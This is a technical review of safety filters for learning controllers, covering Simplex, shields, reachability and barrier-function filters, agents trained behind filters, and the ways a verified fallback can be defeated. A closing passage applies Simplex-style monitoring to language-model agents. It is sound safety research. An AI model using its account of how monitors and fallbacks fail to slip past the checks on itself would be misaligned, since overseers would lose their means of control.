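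Their main example is a traffic light where a farm road crosses a highway. The two roads may never have green at the same time, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. The researchers put two bugs into a controller. One occasionally skipped the moment when both roads are red, and the other left the farm road green when an emergency vehicle approached. The shield corrected both. A computer generated the shield in a fraction of a second, using only 41 logic gates and five memory elements.

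After a correction, the shield cannot determine which of the permitted outputs the controller should have given, so it tracks every possibility until later outputs rule some out. Bloem and colleagues also limit how long the shield may depart from the controller's output after a single violation. If a second violation comes before that period ends, the shield still enforces the rules but no longer limits the size of its changes. Generating a shield can become slow as more rules are added. For a circuit that shares a data bus between several devices, some combinations of three or four rules took more than an hour.

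In this form, a shield is closer to Ammann's safety kernel for traffic lights than to Simplex. Both control every variable in their rules, and neither needs a baseline controller or a model of a moving plant. They may share a distant origin in computer security, since the safety kernel came from that field and Schneider's work was about security policies.

When Alshiekh and colleagues extended shields from circuits to physical systems, they had to add a model of the environment, because a controller cannot set the water level in a tank directly, the way it sets the colour of a light. With that model, a shield could reject a command because of the state it would put the plant in, as a Simplex switch does. This change gave shields their closest resemblance to Simplex. They compare their shield to a human teacher who advises a learning agent, an arrangement that reinforcement learning researchers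 had studied since the 1990s.

### Reachability filters came from games against a disturbance

Fisac and colleagues began with the improvised ways researchers had protected learning robots. A trained pilot stood ready to take over a helicopter, a car practised power slides on an empty test track, and an acrobatic quadrotor flew inside a net. The helicopter already had an unverified controller and a trusted human fallback. Fisac and colleagues point out that handing control to a pilot often leads to accidents, and that none of these precautions extends far beyond its own demonstration. They wanted protection that was built into the robot and worked with any learning algorithm.

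Their filter treats the controller and the disturbance as opponents, an idea from the theory of *differential games*. Claire Tomlin, one of the paper's authors, had used game theory by 2000 to design controllers for systems such as air traffic. In 2005 she and two colleagues published a way to compute the states from which a controller can still win against the disturbance. Jeremy Gillula and Tomlin applied the approach to learning in 2012, using a quadrotor that tracked a target on the ground.

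Fisac and colleagues also discuss a 2003 design by Theodore Perkins and Andrew Barto, in which a learning agent switches between several controllers prepared in advance. All of the controllers had desirable safety properties, so the agent could safely choose any of them, but it was limited to what they already did. Simplex also switches between controllers, but it has to handle one that may output anything.

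### Barrier functions and predictive filters came from control theory

Engineers can use a 1942 theorem by Mitio Nagumo to determine whether a plant will stay inside a set. In 2004, Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie used a related idea, the *barrier certificate*, to verify systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switching. A barrier certificate is a function that separates a system's reachable states from its unsafe ones. It proves that a finished system is safe but does not determine which commands the system should receive.

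*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) compares control barrier functions with Eduardo Sontag's extension of Lyapunov functions. An ordinary Lyapunov function decreases under one particular controller. Sontag required only that some available command would make it decrease, so engineers could use the function to design the controller. Engineers can likewise use a control barrier function to design a controller that keeps the system safe.

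*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) applied these functions to adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. At each moment, an optimisation pursued a performance goal through a Lyapunov function and obeyed a safety rule through a barrier function. The engineers designed both parts, so barrier-function filters did not begin as guards for untrusted controllers. To turn the method into a safety filter, one replaces the performance goal with the goal of staying close to whatever command another controller gives.

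Predictive filters have a similar history. Control theorists already used terminal sets in model predictive control to ensure that every plan left the plant a safe way to continue. Wabersich and Zeilinger kept the terminal set and changed the plan's goal to matching the learning agent's command. Hobbs and colleagues equate the terminal set with the backup set in a Simplex switch that simulates its recovery.

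Researchers at MIT had used this technique for aircraft by 2004. Their planner looked only a limited distance ahead, but every plan ended in a circle that the aircraft could fly safely for as long as necessary. Eric Feron, one of the researchers, later co-wrote the tutorial with Hobbs.

Simplex uses some of the same mathematics as barrier functions. Seto and Sha derived their ellipsoids from Lyapunov functions, and a recoverable region is an invariant set. Simplex and barrier functions therefore share an origin in the older theory of stability and invariance.

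### Was it independent discovery?

Shields and reachability filters were most likely invented independently of Simplex. Their inventors describe different problems, build on different methods and give no sign of having started from Simplex. This case is strong but not conclusive, because documents can't show what the inventors had heard informally. The history of the mathematics behind barrier functions and predictive filters explains how those methods arose without Simplex, but Simplex could still have influenced the later decision to put them around untrusted controllers.

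Independent discovery is also plausible because anyone who puts an untrusted controller on a plant that can enter an unrecoverable state will need something like a recoverable region. Hobbs and colleagues write that engineers have "independently reinvented" run-time assurance in many fields. As examples of the general idea of keeping a plan B, they cite household savings, emergency exits in rodents' burrows, and the thread Ariadne gave her lover to find his way out of the Labyrinth.

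The same need can lead to different designs. A *reference governor* changes the target a controller follows, not the controller's commands. Suppose a car with cruise control set to 60 miles an hour is approaching a wall. A safety filter would replace the cruise control's acceleration command with braking, while a reference governor would lower the set speed and let the cruise control brake. A governor works only if the controller follows its target reliably, so it is little help with a controller that might do anything. Hobbs and colleagues treat reference governors as a related approach outside run-time assurance.

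### The people who carried Simplex into learning

The designs that kept the Simplex name are easy to trace back to Sha's original. Phan and colleagues state that the Neural Simplex Architecture is "inspired by" Sha's design and list what they changed. Two of those colleagues, Scott Smolka and Scott Stoller of Stony Brook University, had co-written a 2015 report on run-time assurance with engineers from Barron Associates, the Air Force contractor whose framework began with Simplex.

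Stanley Bak connects several of the groups. He worked with Sha at Illinois on a version of Simplex in 2009 and later on run-time reachability analysis. In 2020 he published work on verifying neural networks with Hobbs, of the Air Force Research Laboratory, and in 2021 described Black-Box Simplex with Smolka and Stoller. Simplex therefore reached learned controllers partly through people who had already worked on it, which is much stronger evidence of descent than similar diagrams.

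These groups also had contact with the researchers who developed shields. Phan and colleagues mention shields as another way to replace an unsafe action during training. Nils Jansen, one of Phan's co-authors, had published a 2016 paper on safe reinforcement learning with Ufuk Topcu, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on shields. Two grants from the Air Force Research Laboratory helped pay for the 2017 paper, four years after the laboratory published its study of run-time assurance.

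Simplex could have influenced shields through any of these contacts, but they came too late to explain the original idea, which Bloem and colleagues published in 2015 with support from the Austrian Science Fund, the European Commission and the US National Science Foundation. The Air Force funding may have steered research on shields towards aircraft and robots, but it isn't evidence of where the researchers got their method.

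The clearest link between the two traditions is a 2023 Simplex paper, *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*, by Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues. Its co-authors include Roderick Bloem and Bettina Könighofer, who had both worked on shields from the start. The paper cites the original Simplex work and describes shields as another kind of runtime assurance, so the inventors of shields clearly knew Simplex and saw the connection by then. The paper is not evidence that they had seen it eight years earlier.

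### A family assembled afterwards

Hobbs and colleagues did much to present Simplex, shields and safety filters as one family. Their 2022 tutorial divides run-time assurance into Simplex designs, which switch to a backup controller, and filters that adjust the command, usually with barrier functions. A separate passage on learning treats shielding as another name for run-time assurance.

These categories describe how a system works. In a table of applications, the tutorial lists the F-16's Auto GCAS under Simplex, along with Tomlin's work on keeping aircraft apart and flight tests of the MIT planner. All of these systems switch to a backup, so the grouping is useful to an engineer choosing a design. It doesn't show that they descended from Simplex. Auto GCAS cannot have, because engineers were already testing its first version in the mid-1980s, about a decade before Sha's report.

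Control theorists have classified these methods differently. A 2023 survey in *IEEE Control Systems Magazine*, co-written by Zeilinger, groups reachability, barrier functions and predictive methods as "data-driven safety filters". A 2024 review by Kai-Chieh Hsu, Haimin Hu and Jaime Fisac proposes a common framework for comparing safety filters. Researchers now draw on these methods together. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), on safe control with learned models of the world, cites the 2023 survey and the original papers on all three methods.

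Some writers use "Simplex" for the whole arrangement, including shields. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to build vehicles and robots that use large AI models. The plan includes a Simplex layer with a learned controller, a monitor, a verified safe controller, and "shielding or switching mechanisms" to intervene. Taylor Johnson, a co-author, had worked with Bak and Sha on run-time reachability. Engineers can combine shields with Simplex in this way, but a reader who first learned of shields from such a plan could easily think they began as part of Simplex.

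Simplex probably had little influence on the invention of the general filters and much more on how engineers later used and classified them. Its clearest descendants are the designs that keep a separate baseline controller and a region from which that controller can recover, and whose authors credit Simplex for the idea.

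## What happens to an agent trained behind a safety filter?

Sha and his colleagues designed Simplex for advanced controllers that were finished before installation, so a controller stays the same however often the switch overrides it. A learning agent changes while the filter is overriding it, and what it learns depends on how the training treats each intervention.

Suppose the car is 6.375 metres from the wall and moving at 3.5 metres per second. The agent commands full acceleration, the switch brakes instead, and half a second later the car is slower and still safe. The learning algorithm stores each step as a state, an action, a reward and the next state. If the algorithm credits accelerating with the reward that braking earned, the agent learns that accelerating towards a nearby wall is harmless.

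The agent also cannot tell its bad proposals apart, because holding speed, accelerating gently and accelerating fully all lead to the same braking and the same result. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) call this *action aliasing* and warn that it makes common learning algorithms overvalue unsafe actions.

### What the algorithm can record

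| What the algorithm stores | The example from the car | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Accelerating left the car safe | How the car behaves with the filter on |
| Proposed action, with a penalty for the intervention | Accelerating left the car safe but cost points | To avoid proposals that the filter rejects |
| Executed action | Braking left the car safe | How the car responds to braking, but nothing about accelerating |
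| Both actions | Braking left the car safe, and accelerating would have made a crash unavoidable | What each action does, if the simulation is accurate |

Storing both requires a model that can predict the result of the rejected action. Neural Simplex uses this kind of prediction to retrain its network.

It can be correct to credit the outcome to the action the agent proposed, even though the filter replaced it. If the filter is on whenever the car drives, commanding acceleration near the wall does result in braking. The training example becomes misleading only if someone removes the filter.

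### An experiment with 880 agents

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) compared all of these options except storing both actions. An ablation study removes parts of a system one at a time to find out what each contributes. Hobbs of the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped fund the work, was a co-author.

The researchers tried to reproduce earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning and found unfair comparisons. Some gave the protected agents easier starting positions or better-tuned settings. Others made the unprotected agents keep learning after a crash that no real machine would survive. Once they corrected for these problems, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

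They therefore trained ten agents, each with a different random seed, for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, filter and training arrangement. They then tested every finished agent 100 times, with the filter on and with it off.

One task was the inverted pendulum that Cheng and colleagues had used. In the others, a 12-kilogram spacecraft had to move in two or three dimensions to dock with another. It started at rest 100 to 150 metres away and had to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The filter enforced a speed limit that fell from about 0.5 metres per second at 150 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres. The limits came from earlier docking studies by Kyle Dunlap, a co-author.

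The study used two standard learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is *on-policy*, so it learns from actions its current policy has just chosen. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is *off-policy*, so it can also learn from older examples or another controller's actions. For docking, the study tested four filters: a Simplex switch and a barrier function filter, each with a precomputed safe set and with a simulated recovery.

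The table gives the percentage of trials in which PPO agents docked, when the algorithm stored their proposed actions.

| Task and filter | No penalty, filter on | No penalty, filter off | Penalty, filter on | Penalty, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, switch, precomputed set | 85 | 83 | 88 | 89 |
| 2D, switch, simulated recovery | 92 | 34 | 73 | 46 |
| 2D, barrier, precomputed set | 96 | 23 | 93 | 80 |
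| 2D, barrier, simulated recovery | 96 | 19 | 95 | 77 |
| 3D, switch, precomputed set | 60 | 55 | 94 | 93 |
| 3D, switch, simulated recovery | 50 | 44 | 89 | 92 |
| 3D, barrier, precomputed set | 68 | 54 | 89 | 89 |
| 3D, barrier, simulated recovery | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The last filter was probably faulty or far too strict. It intervened at almost every step, and even agents trained without a filter docked only 3% of the time when this filter was on, compared with 80% with no filter.

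### Do agents come to depend on the filter?

Hamilton and colleagues found that agents trained behind a safety filter sometimes come to depend on it. In a two-dimensional docking task, three of the four groups of agents that trained without a penalty docked far less often once the filter was off. Each comparison used the same agents with and without the filter, so differences in training cannot explain the drop.

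A test for dependence on the filter also has to count broken rules, because an agent can complete its task without the filter and still need it to stay within the limits. With the filter off, the agents in the table's first row, which trained without a penalty, docked almost as often but broke the speed limit on an average of 155 of their 230 steps. The agents trained with a penalty broke it on an average of 1.2 of their 703 steps.

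The penalty did not always work, perhaps because it was sometimes too small. A docking agent lost 0.001 points for each intervention and earned one point for docking. With the filter on, the penalised agents in the third row relied on it for about 200 steps per trial, so they lost only 0.2 points. When the switch with a precomputed set intervened, it seems to have let the spacecraft go slightly over the speed limit, which deducted at least another 0.1 points per step. Agents trained with that switch and the penalty learned to avoid interventions almost completely. Hamilton and colleagues left studying the effect of the penalty's size to later work.

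Storing the executed action worked badly with PPO. Those agents docked in no more than 3% of trials, and without the filter they kept the pendulum within its limits for an average of 65 of 200 steps. SAC agents trained the same way kept it there for all 200. A likely reason is that PPO's calculations assume the current policy chose the stored action, which is false when the filter chose it. SAC rarely learned to dock under any arrangement, but the researchers reused rewards designed for PPO, so this is weak evidence about SAC itself.

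They concluded that the switch with a precomputed set was the best filter for training. The evidence for that ranking is weaker than the evidence for dependence on the filter. Four groups of PPO agents trained for the two-dimensional task with no filter and a penalty for speeding. Their training should have differed only by chance, yet their docking rates when tested without a filter ranged from 68% to 93%. A 20-point gap between two filters could therefore be due to chance, even with ten seeds.

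Overall, training without a filter and penalising broken rules was the most reliable arrangement, followed by training with both a filter and a penalty. A well-designed reward mattered more than safe exploration. However, training without a filter is acceptable only in a simulator, where crashes do no damage.

### Learning from the trusted controller

A simulator never matches the real machine exactly, so an agent may have to keep learning on the machine itself. Sha returned to Simplex for this purpose with Hongpeng Cao, Yanbing Mao, Yihao Cai and Marco Caccamo. In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024), they call the learning agent the student and the trusted controller the teacher.

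The switch uses an ellipsoid like the one in Seto and Sha's pendulum study, with a value of 1 at its edge. On the four-legged robot, the teacher takes over when the value reaches 0.65 and stays in control for ten steps. It steers the robot towards a point nearer the middle of the ellipsoid, using a model of the robot that it updates for the current state. Calculating the control law takes 0.01 to 0.04 seconds, so the teacher runs continuously alongside the student to have a command ready when needed.

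While the teacher is in control, the algorithm stores the teacher's action in place of the student's. The takeover protects the robot and produces examples of how to recover from the edge of the safe region. The student can learn from these examples because its algorithm is off-policy.

Cao and colleagues trained the student in a simulator to walk at 0.6 metres per second, then told the real robot to walk at 0.35. The robot had to keep its height within 12 centimetres of the target and stay within limits on speed and turning. The simulator-trained student broke these limits on the real robot, even though its training had included random delays and forces. It still broke them after 20 more practice runs without a teacher. With the teacher, the robot stayed within its limits from the first 15-second run. The researchers switched the teacher off in the 20th run, after about five minutes of practice,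 and the student still walked safely. This was a demonstration on one robot, so it does not establish how reliably students learn to stay safe without a teacher.

Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, changed how the student uses these examples. Dangerous states are rare, so an algorithm that picks examples at random seldom practises recovering from them. Real-DRL keeps the teacher's examples separate from the student's and draws more from the teacher's as the robot gets closer to the edge. In the simplest version, if the ellipsoid value is *V* and each update uses *L* examples, the number from the teacher is

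min(*L*, ⌈*LV*⌉)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With five examples per update, the algorithm uses one of the teacher's when *V* is 0.2 and only the teacher's when *V* is 1.

The researchers kicked the real robot, pushed it sideways and dropped a load of about four pounds on its back, and they report that it stayed safe. They also compared several designs, each trained for 4,500 attempts, on a simulated robot crossing rough ground with patches of ice.

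| Design | Waypoints reached | Outcome | Time (s) | Energy (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time assurance | 2 | Fell | – | – |
| Neural Simplex | 2 | Collided | – | – |
| Teacher alone | 4 | Finished | 55.5 | 26,818 |
| Real-DRL | 4 | Finished | 45.3 | 21,742 |

The teacher could do the whole job alone, so learning made the robot faster and more efficient but was not necessary for safety. Mao and colleagues give only one result per design, which makes the ranking of the failed designs unreliable. In a separate test that involved balancing a pole on a moving cart (a cart-pole), the student rarely needed the teacher after 50 attempts.

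The same group has repeated the approach on other robots. *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (Cai, Mao and colleagues, 2025) applies it to walking over natural terrain, and *Runtime Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses two different four-legged robots.

### Training an agent to work without the filter

Designers may want to remove the filter after training because it needs too much computing power, or because the real machine cannot measure its own state accurately enough. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tested how well agents cope without the filter. They describe Dunlap's docking study as using a fixed penalty, and cite a later spacecraft inspection study that Dunlap co-wrote as an example of filtering an agent's commands during training. Their own method combines a barrier function filter with a penalty that grows with the size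 of the filter's correction.

The agents had to cross a flat area to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table shows how often they succeeded in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Filter on in use | Filter off in use |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or extra penalty | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

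Agents trained with only the filter did worse without it than agents trained with no protection. In tests with the filter off, almost all the improvement came from the penalty. Adding the filter to the penalty during training gained eight layouts in a thousand, which could be chance, though the gap widened to about four percentage points when the agents trained with random disturbances. Yang and colleagues also used the combined method to train a humanoid robot in simulation. The real robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs 30 centimetres high without a filter.

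The penalty was much less effective when several robots had to avoid each other. Gadipudi and colleagues trained groups of three simulated robots with Yang and colleagues' method, then removed the filter. When the robots controlled their acceleration, as real vehicles do, at least one collision occurred in 23% to 67% of trials. With four obstacles, few robots reached their goals. The penalty discouraged them from approaching anything, but every route through a crowded crossing passes close to something.

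Whichever action is stored, the agent gets almost no examples of near-collisions because the filter prevents them, and the agent may enter such states as soon as the filter is removed. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore create artificial near-collisions, compute the filter's action in each, and train the agent to imitate that action. This avoids dangerous driving because the robots never have to be in those states.

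They tested each part of their method on three robots and four obstacles, with the filter off:

| Training with the filter on | Trials with a collision |
|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% |
| An algorithm that learns only from executed actions | 8.0% |
| The same algorithm, plus imitation of the filter | 0% |

Learning from executed actions helped a great deal here, unlike in Hamilton and colleagues' experiments with PPO. The algorithm was off-policy and did not estimate the value of actions no robot had carried out. But learning from executed actions alone was not enough for larger groups. When the researchers put 16 robots together without retraining them, collisions occurred in every trial without imitation and in 7% of trials with imitation.

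Gadipudi and colleagues also derive a limit on how far an unfiltered robot can intrude into its safety margin. If the barrier rule is d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*ch* and the agent's commands never break it by more than ν, then *h* never falls below −ν/*c* for robots that control their velocity directly. For example, if *c* is 2 per second and ν is 0.1 metres per second, the robot can intrude by at most 5 centimetres. This limit holds only if the agent's error stays that small in every state it visits, an assumption that a working filter would not need.

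If an agent must work without the filter, the evidence favours penalising it for unsafe proposals and deliberately training it on near-accidents. If all the training takes place in a simulator, a filter is optional and may add little. If the agent trains on real equipment, the filter has to be on, and an off-policy algorithm that learns from the executed actions is a better choice than one that attributes the results to the actions the agent proposed.

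### Training an agent to work with the filter

An agent's dependence on the filter matters much less if the filter will stay on. The agent can treat the filter as part of the machine, as a driver gets used to anti-lock brakes. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent can learn this way and still reach the best performance that the safety rules allow. This contradicts the common belief that a filter must limit what an agent can learn. But a filter that blocks safe commands can still make the agent slower.

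Newer designs train the agent with the filter in place. *FAITH* (2026) does this and leaves safety out of the reward, so that the agent does not have to trade safety against performance. An agent trained with one filter and deployed with another has learned to control a slightly different system. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keeps the same filter in training and deployment, so that the agent learns tactics that avoid unnecessary interventions.

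Whether to add a penalty is less clear. A penalty made almost no difference to Yang and colleagues' agents with the filter on. In Hamilton and colleagues' three-dimensional docking task, it raised success from 50–68% to about 90% with the three filters that worked. In two dimensions, it made little difference with three filters and reduced success from 92% to 73% with the fourth. *Learning When to Act* (2026) found that pendulum, cart-pole and quadrotor agents did worse without the filter and its penalty, but it removed both together, so the result does not show which one helped.

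If an agent will keep its filter after training, the best starting point is to train it with that filter and credit the actions it proposes rather than the filter's replacements. A penalty for interventions is worth adding when they cause problems, such as stopping a delivery or carrying a small risk of failure. In the two-dimensional docking task with the precomputed switch, the penalty reduced interventions from 242 steps per trial to about one, and the agents docked slightly more often.

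## What can defeat a verified fallback?

The Simplex proof holds whatever command the advanced controller outputs, so a protected system can fail only if one of the proof's other assumptions is false. The proof assumes that the baseline controller runs when needed, the plant behaves as its model predicts, the switch receives the plant's true state, and the safety rules are right. Any of these assumptions can be false even if the baseline controller's code is correct.

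### Faults that stop both controllers

When Simplex runs on a single computer, a crash of the operating system can stop both controllers and the switch together.

System-Level Simplex moves the trusted parts to separate hardware. Bak's thesis, *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* (2009), applies this design to an industrial case study. Bak designed the hardware and software together to eliminate whole classes of software bugs. He used a model checker to help create and verify the decision logic, then generated it in VHDL, a language for describing circuits. Such a circuit doesn't depend on an operating system that could crash or share a processor with programs that could delay it.

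Extra hardware adds weight and needs space and power that a small robot may not have. Nesti and colleagues therefore kept everything on one chip and used a *hypervisor*, a small program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. One runs the neural network on Linux, and the other runs the safe controller and the monitor. Only the second can access the motors. Each has its own processor cores and memory, so the safe controller and monitor should keep running if the neural network's virtual machine crashes or is overloaded.

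The researchers' first test system was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that must balance upright at the end of a motor-driven arm. Every two milliseconds, the monitor checked that the state was recoverable and that a fresh command had arrived from the network, so it treated a late command as a fault. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest command took 3.976 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond control period. That left very little margin, but a late command would only have handed control to the safe controller. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the monitor switched to the safe controller, which restored the pendulum's balance.

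The monitor checked only the pendulum's present state and didn't predict the next one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a single bad command could therefore carry the pendulum beyond recovery. They lacked the computing time for a prediction and relied on their ellipsoid being much smaller than the true recoverable region. They found no unrecoverable state in simulations that started from the ellipsoid's edge and varied the model's parameters by 5%, which is good evidence but not the proof that Simplex offers.

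The second test system was a rover that drove about 20 metres along a corridor, measuring distances with a LiDAR laser scanner. As it approached an obstacle, the safe controller capped its speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and then stopped it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safe side ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They also simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands over the internet. The caps held, and the rover finished the course. The attack only changed the commands sent by the network's side and did not try to break out of the virtual machine, so it tested the speed limits more than the isolation.

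On the rover, the safe side ran a cut-down Linux and the Robot Operating System, which the researchers say sometimes behaved unexpectedly. The trusted side therefore included a lot of unverified software. Both virtual machines also depended on the same hypervisor, chip and power supply.

### Damage that changes the plant

When damage changes the plant so much that its recoverable region is no longer valid, RSimplex relies on its extra monitor, which works from the equation

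*ẋ* = *Ax* + *Bu* + *f*

where *Ax* + *Bu* is the model's prediction of how the state changes and *f* is everything the model leaves out. The monitor knows the state and the command, so it can estimate *f* from the difference between the predicted and actual motion. It filters out rapid fluctuations first. The estimate stays correct even if the advanced controller outputs nonsense, because the monitor uses whatever command the plant received.

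In a healthy plant, *f* is small. Engineers supply constants *l* and *b* such that its size never exceeds *l*‖*x*‖ + *b*, and the monitor calls in the baseline controller when the filtered estimate is larger than this limit allows. The baseline controller then uses the same estimate. In one version its command is

*u* = *Kx* − *f̂*

where *Kx* steers the plant towards its target and *f̂*, the filtered estimate of *f*, cancels most of the damage's effect. The filter makes the cancellation imperfect, which is why RSimplex has to shrink the region.

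Wang and colleagues simulated damage that made an aircraft's pitching motion unstable. The monitor detected the damage within 0.2 seconds in 99.9% of 5,000 runs with different starting states and failure times. They had turned the baseline controller off to study the monitor, so these runs did not test recovery. In a separate simulation with the baseline controller on, a pendulum on a cart with damaged wheels wobbled briefly, then settled without exceeding its limits.

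Quick detection is not enough if the damage has already made the state unrecoverable. Suppose the car from the earlier examples is 6.375 metres from the wall and moving at 3.5 metres per second when it reaches ice that halves its braking. It could stop in 6.125 metres on a dry road, but it needs 12.25 metres on the ice. The car will hit the wall however quickly a monitor notices the ice.

To allow for damage, engineers have to shrink the fallback's verified safe region before any damage occurs, and if they allow for too much, there may be no region left. Cancelling a disturbance also requires spare actuator capacity, and a car that is already braking as hard as it can has none.

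### A false picture of the world

Even a fully verified recovery manoeuvre could kill the pilot if the aircraft's navigation unit failed. Hobbs and colleagues warn that an F-16's Auto GCAS might then roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

Range checks like those in ASTM F3269 catch the crudest errors, and a regular "heartbeat" signal from each component shows that it is still running. A slightly wrong reading passes these checks, so the switch also needs a bound on how far the reading can be from the true state. With that bound, it can accept a command only if the plant would stay in the recoverable region from every state consistent with the reading.

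For the car, suppose the distance reading may be wrong by up to half a metre and the speed reading by up to 0.2 metres per second. When the sensors show 3.5 metres per second, the car may really be doing 3.7 and need 6.845 metres to stop. It may also be half a metre closer than the sensors show, so the measured distance must be at least 7.345 metres for the car to be classed as recoverable, instead of 6.125 with perfect sensors. This restores the guarantee as long as the errors stay within both limits, but the fallback takes over earlier.

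An error limit does not cover an object that the system has missed. For example, a half-metre limit on the error in each detected pedestrian's position does not apply to a pedestrian who was never detected. Zheng and colleagues describe such a case, in which a pedestrian is missing from a vehicle's description of the scene. Every later step of reasoning can follow correctly from that description and still be wrong about the road.

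The limits are also weaker when the measurements come from a neural network. Engineers can use the network's past errors to calculate a range that should contain the true value with a chosen probability. If the range is right 99.9% of the time and the switch checks it ten times a second, the range will be wrong about once every 100 seconds. Most of those errors would be harmless because the car is usually far from a wall, but engineers would have to show this in their safety argument. The probability also holds only in conditions like those where they collected the data.

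A second kind of sensor helps catch missed objects, as it did in the Collins taxiing system. On Nesti and colleagues' rover, the neural network's side had the camera, but the monitor used only LiDAR, which measures distance directly. Such a monitor can enforce only rules about things its own sensor detects. LiDAR can detect an object two metres ahead, but not whether a traffic light is red.

Zheng and colleagues also want perception software to report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, so that the monitor can respond. This helps with fog or a blocked camera, but it would not have helped with the missing pedestrian unless the software could detect that something was missing.

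### Hazards that nobody wrote down

The proof shows that the plant never violates its constraints, but not that those constraints cover every way it could do harm. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers can rarely put everything relevant into one state and one set of constraints. Auto GCAS, for example, must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling or landing, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when its angle of attack is too high. None of these requirements follows from the rule against hitting the ground. If a designer forgot about refuelling, the system could meet its specification and still pull an F-16 up into a tanker.

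Rules for a car on a public road are even harder to write. Zheng and colleagues point out that a phrase such as "maintain a safe distance" has no precise meaning until someone specifies the circumstances and the uncertainty. The requirements are also scattered across regulations, operating procedures, accident reports and people's unstated expectations.

Large AI models can help collect requirements. Zheng and colleagues describe SAFE, a tool that uses these models to turn accident reports and road sketches into simulated crashes for testing. A crash that breaks no written rule would reveal a gap in the rules. Zheng and colleagues also suggest using models to translate requirements into formal logic, but warn that a formula can be valid logic and still omit an important exception. Although a computer can check whether two rules contradict each other, it has no similar way to find a rule that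 is missing from every document, and accident reports mostly cover hazards that have already hurt someone.

### Plants with nowhere safe to go

A baseline controller must be able to keep the plant safe indefinitely, which is harder for a fixed-wing aircraft than for a car that can stop. The aircraft can circle safely only until its fuel runs out, so its fallback must eventually include a landing. Engineers can also settle for a guarantee that covers a limited time, as Hobbs and colleagues mention.

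Small disturbances can defeat a fallback that relies on a safe orbit. Hobbs and colleagues work out two ways a spacecraft could wait near another one without using its engines. It can stay a fixed distance ahead or behind on the same orbit, or drift around the other craft in an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. In the model, it can do either forever, but only at exactly the right speed. The slightest disturbance pushes it off course, and it then needs a controller to steer it back, which uses fuel.

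Stopping can be dangerous too. A car that stops on a railway crossing satisfies its rule against hitting a wall but could be hit by a train, and a medical ventilator that switches itself off may kill the patient. Switching to the fallback also cannot help when every available command breaks some rule. If a wall is ahead and a lorry is close behind, no braking force may be able to prevent both collisions.

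Engineers can try to keep the plant out of such situations, for example by making the car slow down early whenever a lorry is following closely. Otherwise they must decide which harm is worse, as NASA's EVAA does when its monitors conflict. Choosing the lesser harm may be the best option available, but it no longer guarantees safety.

### The cost of allowing for everything

Most of the remedies above make the fallback act earlier. The table shows how they add up for the car when its sensors read 3.5 metres per second.

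| What the switch allows for | Distance the sensors must show (m) |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a perfect emergency stop | 6.1 |
| Sensor errors of 0.5 m and 0.2 m/s | 7.3 |
| Also a steady push towards the wall of 0.2 m/s² | 9.1 |
| Also half a second of full acceleration before braking starts | 14.1 |

The final distance is more than twice the first, although the worst errors, the strongest push and the worst command will rarely happen together. A car working in a small yard might spend most of its time under the baseline controller.

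How much caution is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Hobbs and colleagues compare Auto GCAS with a lift. A lift door should reopen whenever someone might be in the way, because a false alarm only delays passengers who could usually take the stairs. False alarms are much more harmful in a fighter, and the priorities of Auto GCAS reflect this.

Adding more fallbacks can reduce unnecessary takeovers. Wang and colleagues propose several baseline controllers, each with its own recoverable region. The advanced controller may act anywhere in the combined region, and the switch then chooses a baseline controller whose region contains the current state. They note that this would also work for ordinary Simplex. However, engineers have to verify every extra controller, so the trusted part of the system grows.

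Another way is to relax the limits, as Nesti and colleagues did for the rover. Their corridor was only about two metres wide, and cautious limits at the sides would have caused many needless stops. They made the side zones smaller because the network never commanded more than one metre per second. Their simulated attack then doubled that speed. The rover still avoided the walls, but the argument for the smaller zones had relied on an assumption about the untrusted controller.

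Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance when the system is not critical to safety or to its mission, or when ordinary testing or exhaustive verification already gives enough confidence in the controller. A monitor and a fallback give certifiers more evidence to examine and attackers more openings. Hobbs and colleagues also say that run-time assurance should add to existing confidence in the primary controller, not replace it. The failures above suggest that a system is also a poor candidate if its fallback cannot reach a lasting safe state, or can do so only from a region too small to work in.

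### From vehicles to software agents

Language models now act as *agents*, carrying out tasks by operating other software, and some engineers want to guard them with Simplex. The October 2026 research agenda by Zheng and colleagues stays fairly close to the original design. Its vehicles and robots are still physical plants with models, and the fallback can still be emergency braking or a safe hover, but the switch would also monitor signs that the AI model is unreliable, such as high uncertainty. The thresholds for these signs come from tests, and Zheng and colleagues say they are not formal guarantees. The paper reports no experiment with the complete design.

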